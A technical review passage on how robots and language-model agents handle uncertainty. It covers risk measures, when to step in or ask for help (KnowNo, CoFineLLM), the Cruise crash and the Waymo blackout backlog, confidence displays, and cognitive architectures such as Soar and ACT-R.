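The oven has the lowest average cost. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome, and the planner minimises average cost within that limit. A 1% limit on the chance of losing 100 or more rules out the oven, so the robot uses the microwave. The constraint doesn't account for how far a loss exceeds 100, so a fire that costs 3,000 counts the same as one that costs 3 million.

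Conditional value at risk (CVaR), shown in the last column, is the average cost over a chosen share of outcomes, here the worst 1%. Of all microwave jobs, 0.1% end in fire and cost 3,000 each, and the next worst 0.9% cost 1 each. The CVaR is therefore (0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 1) / 1 ≈ 301, and a robot that minimises CVaR asks before acting.

Each measure therefore picks a different plan. A household robot should probably apply a strict chance constraint on fires and injuries, then choose the remaining plan with the lowest average cost. The constraint has to cover a stated period, because at ten jobs a day, a limit of 0.1% per job would allow a fire about every 100 days.

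CVaR is more informative about severity, but it is hard to estimate because it depends on the rarest data. If engineers recorded 1,000 microwave jobs and none ended in fire, they would calculate a CVaR of 1.

### Whether stepping in would help

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the robot is holding the wrong bowl, and asking carries a loss of 5. If the robot is about to set the bowl on the counter, a mistake carries a loss of only 2, because it can swap the bowls later. Asking would therefore avoid an average loss of 0.6. If the robot is about to start the microwave, asking would avoid an average loss of 30.

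The intervention advantage is the expected utility of stepping in minus the expected utility of continuing. It is −4.4 at the counter and +25 at the microwave, although the risk of error is the same. Lin and colleagues give a similar pair of examples for software agents, which can usually close a file they opened by mistake but may be unable to undo sending an email to the wrong person.

Intervention is also pointless when the attempt can no longer be saved. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a controller loses by ignoring this. They used ALFWorld, the simulated household, because it lets researchers replay an attempt up to any point. From the same point, they compared letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. They measured the loss as regret, which is the utility of the best option minus the utility of the controller's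 choice.

Among situations with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of situation were mixed along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibration does not help, because it changes the scores without changing their order. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret at 0.318.

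The researchers then changed only what the model learned to predict, keeping the same input features, type of model and decision rule. Regret was 0.513 when the model predicted failure and 0.094 when it predicted the utility of handing over.

That comparison used an idealised expert, so they also ran 300 new tasks with a stronger language model, GPT-5.4, as the helper. A controller based on predicted failure handed over 48% of the tasks and had a 37% success rate. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% and had a 45% success rate. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate.

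These results come mostly from one simulation and from agents built on small models. The gain was much smaller on mathematics questions, and on HotpotQA it could be due to chance. In both tests, the intervention was a second check by the same model. For mathematics, replacing that check with the correct answer raised the gain from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the gain was small partly because the check was weak.

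An intervention can also spoil an attempt that was going to succeed. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a simple condition for when stepping in raises the success rate:

p > d / (r + d),

where p is the chance of failure, r is the share of failing attempts that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successful ones that it ruins. If it rescues 20% and ruins 5%, it helps when p is above 20%. If those figures are reversed, p has to be above 80%. In that paper's experiments, intervention consistently hurt agents that usually succeeded. Where it helped, the gains were only about 1 to 3 percentage points.

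### A fallback that did harm

Stopping or pulling over can be dangerous, though engineers often treat both as safe by definition. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car braked, but it struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet farther to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging her beneath it.

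Cruise (2024) released an analysis of the cause by Exponent, an engineering firm it had commissioned. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front, so it classified the impact as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to a side collision was to pull over into the outermost lane.

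The car was already in that lane, but the software rejected the position because its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The car stopped because a mismatch in the wheels' rotation triggered a different safety response. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the components were apparently working as designed.

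Such a manoeuvre aims for a stopped state called a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this state does not necessarily have the lowest possible risk. In that crash, remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least their approval before moving again.

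The threshold rule supports this argument. If blocking a lane has a loss of 1 and moving with a person under the car has a loss of 10,000, the car should move only when the chance that someone is there is below 0.01%. The car had just hit something that its software treated as a possible person, and it was not reliably tracking the object's position. Waiting a few seconds would have done little harm and could have provided the missing information.

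NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes Cruise's recall of the collision detection software in 950 vehicles' driving systems. Cruise reported that the updated software would have kept the car still in this collision. The update corrects the response to one kind of impact, so engineers still have to check for other situations in which pulling over is the wrong fallback.

### Where the models and costs would come from

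The main objection to these methods is that they need numbers nobody has. A POMDP requires a probability and a penalty for every relevant outcome. Sinha and colleagues accept that methods such as chance constraints have worked well for cars, drones and other robots whose unsafe states engineers can describe physically. But a home robot must also avoid serving peanuts to someone with an allergy or leaving a blanket on a heater. Sinha and colleagues consider it extremely hard to define a set of states that captures such hazards, and infeasible to list every rule.

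One reply is that rough estimates of the penalties are often enough. If the risk of a mistake is 30% and the penalty for asking is 5, the robot should ask whenever the penalty for a mistake is above about 17. A ruined microwave is above that cut-off whether it counts as 50 or 500. The reply is weaker for rare disasters, because at a risk of 1% the cut-off rises to 500 and the decision may depend on the disputed number.

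A robot that asks whenever its risk of a mistake exceeds 20% treats a mistake as five times as bad as a question, even if its engineers never stated that ratio. If they write it down, an owner or an assessor can challenge it.

Engineers can also learn the value of an intervention without modelling the whole world. Zhang and colleagues did so by replaying attempts and recording what happened after each option. Running both the continuation and the intervention took about twice as much computation as running the continuation alone. In a separate test with four options, a quarter of the additional runs preserved 92% of the benefit. The researchers still had to choose how heavily to penalise failure, steps and help. The method also needs an environment that can return to exactly the same point, and a real kitchen can't, so a robot builder would need a good simulator. For the simpler condition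 above, a small pilot can estimate how often an intervention rescues an attempt and how often it ruins one.

A robot can also plan less and learn more by acting. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) describes robots that discover hidden properties of objects by handling them, then update their plan and reuse the parts that still apply. This suits actions that the robot can reverse, such as lifting a bowl to find out how heavy it is, but not microwaving the bowl to find out whether it is metal.

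None of these replies helps with a hazard that nobody listed, such as the gold-rimmed bowl, because a simulator built from the same list would not show the bowl sparking.

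## Asking people for help and telling them how sure the system is

A robot that asks its owner for help needs to ask a question the owner can understand and get a correct answer in time. Robots also report their confidence without asking for anything, which helps only if it leads people to rely on them more when they are right and less when they are wrong.

### KnowNo

The best-known method for deciding when a robot should ask is KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023 with the example of the two bowls. It works as follows:

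1. The robot describes the scene in text and gives a language model this description, the owner's instruction and a few worked examples.
2. The model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here".
3. The model then chooses a letter. The probability it gives each letter is the confidence score, so the length of a plan's description does not affect its score.
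4. The robot keeps every option whose confidence passes a conformal threshold, which engineers set using examples with known answers.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it turns them into a question. The person picks the right one, supplies it if the answer is E, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

Ren and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for single decisions and four hours for longer jobs. They also made the threshold slightly stricter than the basic method requires, so that it has a 99% chance of achieving the target success rate with the particular calibration set they drew.

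#### Calibrating whole sequences

Suppose a job takes five steps and the owner wants it planned correctly 85% of the time. If engineers calibrated each step separately at 85% and the errors were independent, the system would keep the right option at all five steps in only 44% of jobs. The steps are also related, because each action affects what the robot faces next.

KnowNo therefore calibrates on complete jobs. Engineers score each calibration job by the lowest confidence the model gave to the correct option at any step, so a job with confidences of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80 scores 0.35. They then choose a threshold that enough of these scores meet. At each step of a new job, the robot builds a set of the options whose confidence meets the threshold. The correct option is in every set if and only if its lowest confidence meets the threshold, so the robot can build each set without knowing the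 later steps.

The drawback is that a single hard step determines the score. Longer jobs have more chances of a low score, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more often, including at easy steps.

#### What the trials found

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to the preferences of a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts, but the robot knew only some of these preferences. In another experiment, a mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects, threw things away and dealt with the two bowls. The comparison method adds options, starting with the one it is most confident in, until their total confidence passes a chosen level. The researchers tuned this level to give the same rate of correct plans as KnowNo in simulation.

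| Trials | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting | Comparison | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Comparison | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In the sorting trials, KnowNo came close to its target, and asking for help nearly doubled the success rate. But a person had to help in 46 of the 50 trials (92%), so users might prefer to sort the food themselves.

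In the kitchen, the robot planned correctly in 87% of trials, which met the target, but completed only 76% of tasks, which did not. Completion could fall below the target because the guarantee covers only planning. It assumes that the text describes every relevant object and that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. For example, a robot that mistook the metal bowl for plastic would ask a well-calibrated question about the wrong objects.

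The guarantee also assumes that the helper always picks the right option if it is offered. If the owner answered one question in twenty wrongly, about three more kitchen tasks in every hundred could fail. Ren and colleagues left human error to future work.

The guarantee still holds with a weaker language model, but the robot asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content, the planner produced correct plans in 87% of the kitchen scenarios, but it asked for help in 86% of them.

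### Training a planner to ask less

KnowNo applies its threshold to a finished model. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, instead train the model with the threshold in view. At intervals during training, they recalculate the threshold for the current model. They then add a penalty to the usual training loss:

penalty = max(0, confidence in the strongest wrong option − threshold).

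The penalty applies only when the correct option is already in the set. For example, if the threshold is 0.20, the correct option scores 0.60 and a wrong option scores 0.30, the penalty is 0.10. It disappears once the wrong option's score falls to 0.20. If the correct option is missing, only the usual loss applies, so the model learns to include the correct option before it learns to remove wrong ones. An earlier loss designed for image classifiers doesn't enforce this order. In these tests, the model learned nothing with that loss, because it started out so confident in wrong options that small changes to the model barely affected the loss.

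The researchers trained Gemma3-1B, a small language model, to plan in a simulated grid world with keys, balls, boxes and doors. Missions included picking up one object and placing it next to another, and the model chose among six actions, such as turning left or going forward. The table compares Gemma3-1B trained with and without the penalty.

| Conformal target | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Missions with no question, ordinary training | Missions with no question, CoFineLLM |
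|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Before any training, the model asked for help at every step, so ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement. The gain from the penalty almost vanishes at the strictest target, where questions are most frequent. Even infrequent questions add up over a mission, so at the 95% target the better planner interrupted half of all missions although it asked at fewer than one step in ten.

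At that target, both versions produced correct plans in 98.7% of missions. They were therefore more cautious than the engineers had asked for, and some of their questions were probably unnecessary.

On 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and a different grid, the penalty cut the share of steps on which the model asked a question from 11.7% to 6%. Coverage stayed above 95% for both models, although the threshold came from the original grid and was not guaranteed to transfer. A home robot would probably not match these figures, because the helper in these tests always knew the answer and the environment gave the model the exact location of everything.

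The same idea can limit messages between machines. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *CommCP* (2026), household robots search for objects in parallel and tell each other what they have seen. Each robot uses a language model to judge whether a sighting is relevant to the other robot's search, and sends a message only if the confidence in that judgement passes a conformal threshold. This keeps its partner from crossing the house to check a weak lead.

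### When a whole fleet asks at once

KnowNo and CoFineLLM both assume that someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark while hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were on the road.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it should proceed, a precaution the company adopted when it had fewer cars. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a concentrated spike, and the backlog left some cars waiting in already congested streets.

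#### Waymo's timeline

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. At a conference on 9 January, the company had claimed that its stoppage data was confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative spoke there of a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo voluntarily released the figures three weeks later.

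Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. Waymo reports no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume, and replies slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion and erratic drivers, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. In Waymo's view, the cars handled the vast majority of situations successfully, and the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking.

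#### The city's timeline

According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), however, San Francisco's agencies identified 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

A stopped car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire, and one was in the way at the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the spike in requests. A city transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes. They spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold.

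The hotline, a second channel between people and the fleet, failed along with the first. SFMTA cautions that its records understate the problem because staff put their duties before paperwork, and that it can be hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut.

#### What went wrong

Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appeared earlier, told Fortune that this looked more like an "operational management failure" than a software failure, because the company could not support so many cars at once. He thought it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

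Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pausing in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should not count as reaching a minimal risk condition. He also speculates that Waymo may have sorted and assigned the cars' requests for help badly. Some cars blocked others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

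A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 800 cars each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes half a minute. Answering them all takes less than seven hours of staff time each hour, so 20 staff can cope easily. If a blackout then makes each car ask after every six minutes of driving, the same staff can still answer only 2,400 questions an hour, or three per car. Each car therefore gets an answer only every 20 minutes, and spends six of those minutes driving and fourteen waiting.

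This can happen even when every car is well calibrated. The blackout raised every car's uncertainty at the same time. The earlier threshold for asking weighs the risk of a mistake against the burden of a question, but here that burden depends on how many other cars are asking. When the queue is long, a car with fairly low uncertainty should need a stronger reason to join it, and a car that does join should wait where it causes no harm.

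### What changed by late 2026

Waymo had already made two changes by the end of January. A sudden rise in questions about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as having a blackout so that cars there ask less often. The second change is probably more useful, because one piece of outside information answers a question that hundreds of cars would otherwise ask separately.

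At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised and described a new system for prioritising operational problems. It declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it has per car, or when its capacity would increase, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Outsiders therefore can't calculate whether the fleet would cope with another spike.

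Under rules California adopted on 28 April, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules also set standards for the training and qualifications of remote staff, with some provisions taking effect later. In August, a bill on emergency response standards for remote operators and local technicians was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly (Conklin, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, 2026).

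Other shared causes have since stopped Waymo's cars. Some ran out of charge over the Fourth of July and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). On 18 November, several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, and the company paused service in the city (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, it announced a pause before the next storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Pausing because of a forecast is closer to what Koopman recommended.

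The cars also still have trouble understanding people. At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). When a car is in their way, San Francisco's firefighters try hand signals before they try to reach its operator.

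### Ways to express uncertainty

A system that isn't asking for help may still need to tell people how sure it is. Psychologists distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. Reporting uncertainty can lower trust and still improve reliance, if people lose trust mainly in the answers that are wrong. Smithson observes in *Trusted autonomy under uncertainty* that existing frameworks on trust, including trust in autonomous systems, have not fully worked out how trust relates to uncertainty.

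#### Numbers and words

When a robot says "I am 90% sure," its owner needs to know what it is sure of. A kitchen robot might be 90% sure that the owner means the plastic bowl, that the bowl it is holding is plastic, or that it can carry the bowl to the microwave without dropping it.

A confidence score can also change people's behaviour without improving their results. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked participants to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model. Participants who saw the model's confidence scores followed its predictions more when the scores were high and less when they were low, but their accuracy did not improve. A likely reason is that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so participants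 who rejected a doubtful prediction had nothing better to replace it with.

Phrases such as "very likely" are easier to read than numbers, but people interpret them differently. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers what probabilities they attached to such phrases in climate reports, which define "very likely" as more than 90%. The volunteers' figures were less extreme than the reports' definitions, but came closer when the number appeared beside the phrase.

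The way a system words its doubt also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, and some of them saw answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, though some still accepted its errors. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

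#### Sets and displays

A system can express its uncertainty by showing people a set of possible answers, called a prediction set, instead of a number. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people labelled items with help from a model. Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. A conformal set is short when the model's uncertainty is low, so people can use its length to judge how far to rely on the model.

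Prediction sets look less useful when compared with a single best guess. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) found that sets offered some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. On easy images they did no better than simpler displays, and sometimes worse. A robot may therefore only add work if it lists three bowls when it could name the right one.

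A display can show uncertainty continuously. *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin et al., 2013) describes a study in which 59 drivers used a simulated automated car in snow, and some of them were shown how well the car could cope. Those drivers took over faster when they needed to, trusted the system less, and spent less time looking at the road. Looking at the road less is a benefit if the display is reliable, but if the display fails to show a problem, these drivers are less likely than the others to notice it.

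### Reports of expected competence

Before a robot starts a job, its owner may want to know whether it is capable of the job. Factorized machine self-confidence, which Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues developed at the University of Colorado, divides that judgement into five factors.

| Factor | In the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Has the system understood what the user wants? | "The bowl" fits two objects |
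| Do its models and data fit this situation? | It has learned from few enamelled bowls |
| Is its planning method good enough for the problem? | It had time to simulate only a few plans |
| Is the expected outcome acceptable? | It will probably finish before dinner |
| How has it done on similar jobs? | It has heated 40 meals here and spilled one |

With separate scores, the owner can see whether the robot needs a clearer instruction (a low score on the first factor) or more computing time (a low score on the third), which a single overall score would hide. But the robot calculates its planning and outcome scores from its own model, so it can predict an excellent outcome even when that model is wrong. The second factor is meant to catch this. It is probably the hardest to calculate, because the robot has to judge its model without a better one to compare it with.

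Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, address the outcome factor when engineers have no formula for how the world behaves. They train a generative model on the agent's experience, use it to simulate many complete attempts from the current starting point, and count how often each outcome occurs. If the robot drops the bowl in 12 of 100 simulated attempts, it can report a 12% risk of dropping it. This estimate is more useful to an owner than an average over all jobs because it applies to a specific task and starting position.

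In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested whether a robot's reports of its own confidence help the people working with it. Participants in an online study worked with a robot that had to navigate a grid, and they could switch at any time between steering it themselves and letting it steer. Seeing a report based on machine self-confidence before the task brought their use of the autonomous mode closer in line with the robot's actual ability. Performance improved, but their reported trust rose only slightly.

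That is encouraging, but participants in the online grid task had only one robot to attend to and nothing to lose. An owner who reads the same report every evening for a year may stop reading it, and a study that lasts under an hour can't detect that. The report was also designed to be informative, and text that isn't can mislead people. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025), longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers, even though the answers were no more accurate.

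### A checklist for questions and confidence reports

Engineers can check each question or report against the following points before a system goes into use:

- **Effect of the answer.** At least two possible answers should lead to different actions. If staff would say "proceed" almost every time, the system should probably proceed.
- **Ability to answer.** The owner knows which bowl they want but may not know what it is made of. The second question needs a sensor or a label.
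- **Options.** The question should name the alternatives in terms the person can see, such as "the blue bowl or the steel one", and allow "neither".
- **Event and period.** A confidence report should state what might go wrong and when, as in "a 12% chance that I drop the bowl on the way to the microwave".
- **Source of the number.** Engineers should have compared it with results from similar jobs, including jobs where a person gave a wrong or late answer.
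- **Waiting.** The system needs a safe place and posture to wait in, and a plan for when no answer comes.
- **Simultaneous requests.** The people who answer should be able to handle a shared cause such as a power cut. One message about that cause should settle the doubt for every machine it affects.
- **Volume.** Engineers should count interruptions per job and per day as well as per step.
- **Effect on people.** A trial with the intended users should measure whether they accept more correct actions and fewer wrong ones. Asking how much they trust the system does not measure that.

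## How cognitive architectures represent and use uncertainty

A cognitive architecture fixes the kinds of memory a robot has, how it chooses actions and how it learns. These determine where the robot can record uncertainty. The contents of the memories can vary, so engineers can use the same architecture in a kitchen and a warehouse.

Most architectures run a repeating decision cycle. In each cycle, the kitchen robot reads its sensors and updates its working memory, which holds the current situation. It then retrieves relevant knowledge from long-term memory, chooses an action and starts it. Learning changes the long-term memory for later cycles. Uncertainty can arise at any of these points, but few architectures represent it at every one.

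### Why there is no agreed definition

In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimate that about 300 cognitive architectures exist. They found 195 in surveys, online catalogues and search results, and reviewed 84. They required each reviewed architecture to have a working implementation, several peer-reviewed papers, a practical application, and mechanisms for perception, attention, action selection, memory and learning, with some exceptions for new projects.

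Other researchers define cognitive architectures differently. John Laird, co-creator of the Soar architecture, excludes toolkits for building agents, but the developers of one such toolkit, Pogamut, count it as an architecture. Ron Sun, who created CLARION, thinks a psychologically based architecture should model the mental processes behind human behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, a requirement that much robot software would not meet.

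These disagreements arise partly because some architectures are meant to model human thought, including its mistakes, while others are meant to control robots, which should avoid those mistakes. An architecture may therefore include randomness to imitate forgetting, and that randomness may be of no use to an engineer assessing risk.

It can also be hard to tell which abilities belong to the architecture. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that Soar has no real perceptual system for physical sensors, although Rosie, an agent built on Soar, has one. If a Soar robot can represent a blurred image, its builders, rather than Soar, may therefore have provided that ability.

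### Impasses in Soar

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing Soar in the early 1980s. It stores much of its knowledge as if-then rules. Some rules propose actions, known as operators, and others express preferences among them. If the preferences single out one operator, the robot carries it out, and otherwise Soar reaches an impasse.

If two bowls are on the counter, the rules might propose heating either one without giving a preference between them, which causes an impasse called a tie. Impasses also arise when preferences conflict, when no rule proposes anything, or when the robot has chosen an operator but has no rule for carrying it out.

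An impasse creates a subgoal, in this case to choose between the bowls. The robot can recall which bowl the owner used yesterday, simulate both actions, or ask. Once it has an answer, a learning process called chunking turns the reasoning into a new rule so the same impasse does not recur.

An impasse lets doubt change the robot's behaviour without any probabilities, but it arises only when knowledge about what to do is missing or conflicting. If the vision model labels a metal bowl as plastic and the rules favour heating it, no impasse arises. Engineers can also remove a tie between two operators by marking them as equally good, and the robot then picks one at random.

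Chunking can remove uncertainty that a robot should keep. Suppose a robot learns that its owner wants the plastic bowl for porridge. If the new rule isn't limited to porridge, the robot will also stop asking which bowl to use for soup.

### Memory retrieval in ACT-R

John Anderson and colleagues developed ACT-R to model human memory and problem-solving. Each memory has an activation, A, which determines how easily the agent can recall it:

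A = B + Σ W_j S_j, with B = ln(Σ t_k^(−d)).

B rises with frequent and recent use. In its formula, t_k is the time since the kth use, and d, usually 0.5, sets how fast the memory decays. The other sum measures how relevant the memory is to the current situation, with W_j for the attention given to each item in it and S_j for that item's association with the memory. Random noise with scale s is added to A at each attempt, and recall succeeds if the result exceeds a threshold τ. The chance of this is

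P(recall) = 1 / (1 + exp((τ − A) / s)).

With an activation of 1, a threshold of 0 and noise of 0.4, a robot's chance of recalling a memory is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.5)), or about 92%. If the robot then leaves the memory unused until every past use is four times as old, a decay rate of d = 0.5 halves the sum inside the logarithm in the activation formula. The activation therefore falls by ln 2, to 0.31, and the chance of recall falls to 68%.

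The 92% is the chance of retrieving the memory and doesn't measure whether the memory is true. A robot that has often used the false memory "the blue bowl is plastic" will retrieve it easily. In Anderson's theory, activation estimates how likely the agent is to need a memory, so a robot builder would have to store the evidence for the memory separately.

ACT-R also chooses between rules with some randomness. Each rule has a utility U, learned from past rewards, and the chance of choosing it is proportional to exp(U / (√2 s)), where s here is the noise in the utilities. If asking the owner has a utility of 5, heating the bowl has a utility of 4 and s is 0.5, the agent asks 80% of the time and heats the bowl otherwise. This may match how people behave, but a robot should not heat the bowl 20% of the time when it may be metal.

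### Sigma, CLARION and MIDCA

Rosenbloom later created Sigma, which represents probabilities directly. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) describes its core as a generalised probabilistic graphical model, a network whose links represent dependencies between variables. Suppose a camera reading favours plastic by 4 to 1, the bowl's weight favours metal by 8 to 1, and the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the materials were equally likely at first, the combined evidence gives odds of 2 to 1 for metal, a probability of 67%.

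Sigma uses the same kind of network for rules and memory, so uncertainty in perception can reach the decision without being converted to another format. The drawback is that the usual algorithm, which passes messages along the network's links, is exact only when the network has no loops. With loops, it can count the same evidence more than once, as a filter does when it treats repeated camera frames as independent.

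CLARION and MIDCA add a separate part for metacognition, the monitoring and control of the system's own reasoning. CLARION draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, intuitive thinking from deliberate thinking. It pairs neural networks with explicit rules. Its metacognitive part can set goals, adjust learning and change how much the networks and the rules each influence a decision. For example, if the networks had recently chosen the wrong bowl several times, this part could give the rules more weight.

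MIDCA, which Michael Cox and colleagues developed, runs two cycles. In the first, the robot perceives the kitchen, plans and acts. When an observation differs from what the robot expected, such as a supposedly plastic bowl that is too heavy, the robot looks for an explanation and may adopt a new goal. The second cycle applies similar steps to a record of the first. If the planner fails three times on the same problem, the second cycle can switch to another planner.

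Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, reviewed 36 architectures that keep records of their own reasoning. They give the example of a robot that plans to dry laundry outdoors and then receives a forecast of rain. If the robot has stored how it reached the plan, it can revise only the decisions that relied on the old forecast. A single confidence score for the whole plan would not show which decisions to change.

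A metacognitive component can also fail along with the reasoning it monitors. If it receives only the label "plastic", it cannot detect that the vision model's classification was uncertain. In *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy*, Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner (2022) cite earlier work on dependable computing for the point that fault-handling mechanisms also need protection from faults.

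### Active inference

Some researchers would replace this variety of mechanisms with a single principle. Active inference comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, according to which living things act to keep their sensations unsurprising. An agent has a probabilistic model of the world and a set of preferred observations, which it treats as the ones it expects. In a common version, it chooses the action a with the lowest expected free energy:

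G(a) = −(average log probability of the observations under its preferences) − (expected information gain about the state of the world).

The first term favours actions that lead to preferred observations, such as a warm meal, and the second favours actions that reduce uncertainty. Perception, action and curiosity then follow from the same calculation.

The best-known objection is the dark room problem. A robot whose only goal was to avoid surprises could stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Defenders reply that the room would be very surprising to a robot whose preferences include things the room lacks, and that the second term rewards exploration. This reply works, but it makes the robot's behavior depend heavily on its preferences, which engineers have to supply just as they supply rewards in other methods.

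The reward for information creates another difficulty. Suppose the robot can weigh a bowl to find out which of two equally likely materials it is made of, a gain of 1 bit, or turn it over to find out which of eight equally likely patterns is on the base, a gain of 3 bits. If the two actions are otherwise equal, the formula favours checking the pattern, even though the pattern is irrelevant to the meal. In a POMDP, the planning framework described earlier, that information would have no value because it would not change any later action. Engineers can leave the pattern out of the robot's model, but then they have to decide in advance what is relevant.

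Critics also complain that almost any behaviour minimises free energy under some choice of preferences, so no experiment could refute the principle. Defenders answer that the principle is a mathematical framework and that experiments can test specific models built with it. For a robot builder, the practical test is whether such a model outperforms a good planner on the same task.

Rueß mentions active inference as a way for robots to explore unknown terrain cautiously, and lists maximising predictive information as an alternative. Researchers who want a single principle therefore have several to choose from.

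### Probabilistic programming

In probabilistic programming, engineers describe the world as a program that makes random choices. A program describing a kitchen might make a bowl metal 30% of the time and plastic otherwise, then generate a camera reading that is correct 80% of the time. A general-purpose algorithm then infers the probable causes of a real reading.

The simplest algorithm runs the program many times and keeps the runs whose simulated reading matches the real one. In 1,000 runs, about 300 bowls are metal, and 60 of those produce the reading "plastic". The other 700 bowls are plastic, and 560 of those produce the same reading. If the real camera reads "plastic", the chance that the bowl is metal is therefore 60/620, or 9.7%. Engineers can add shared causes of error, such as glare, as further random choices in the program.

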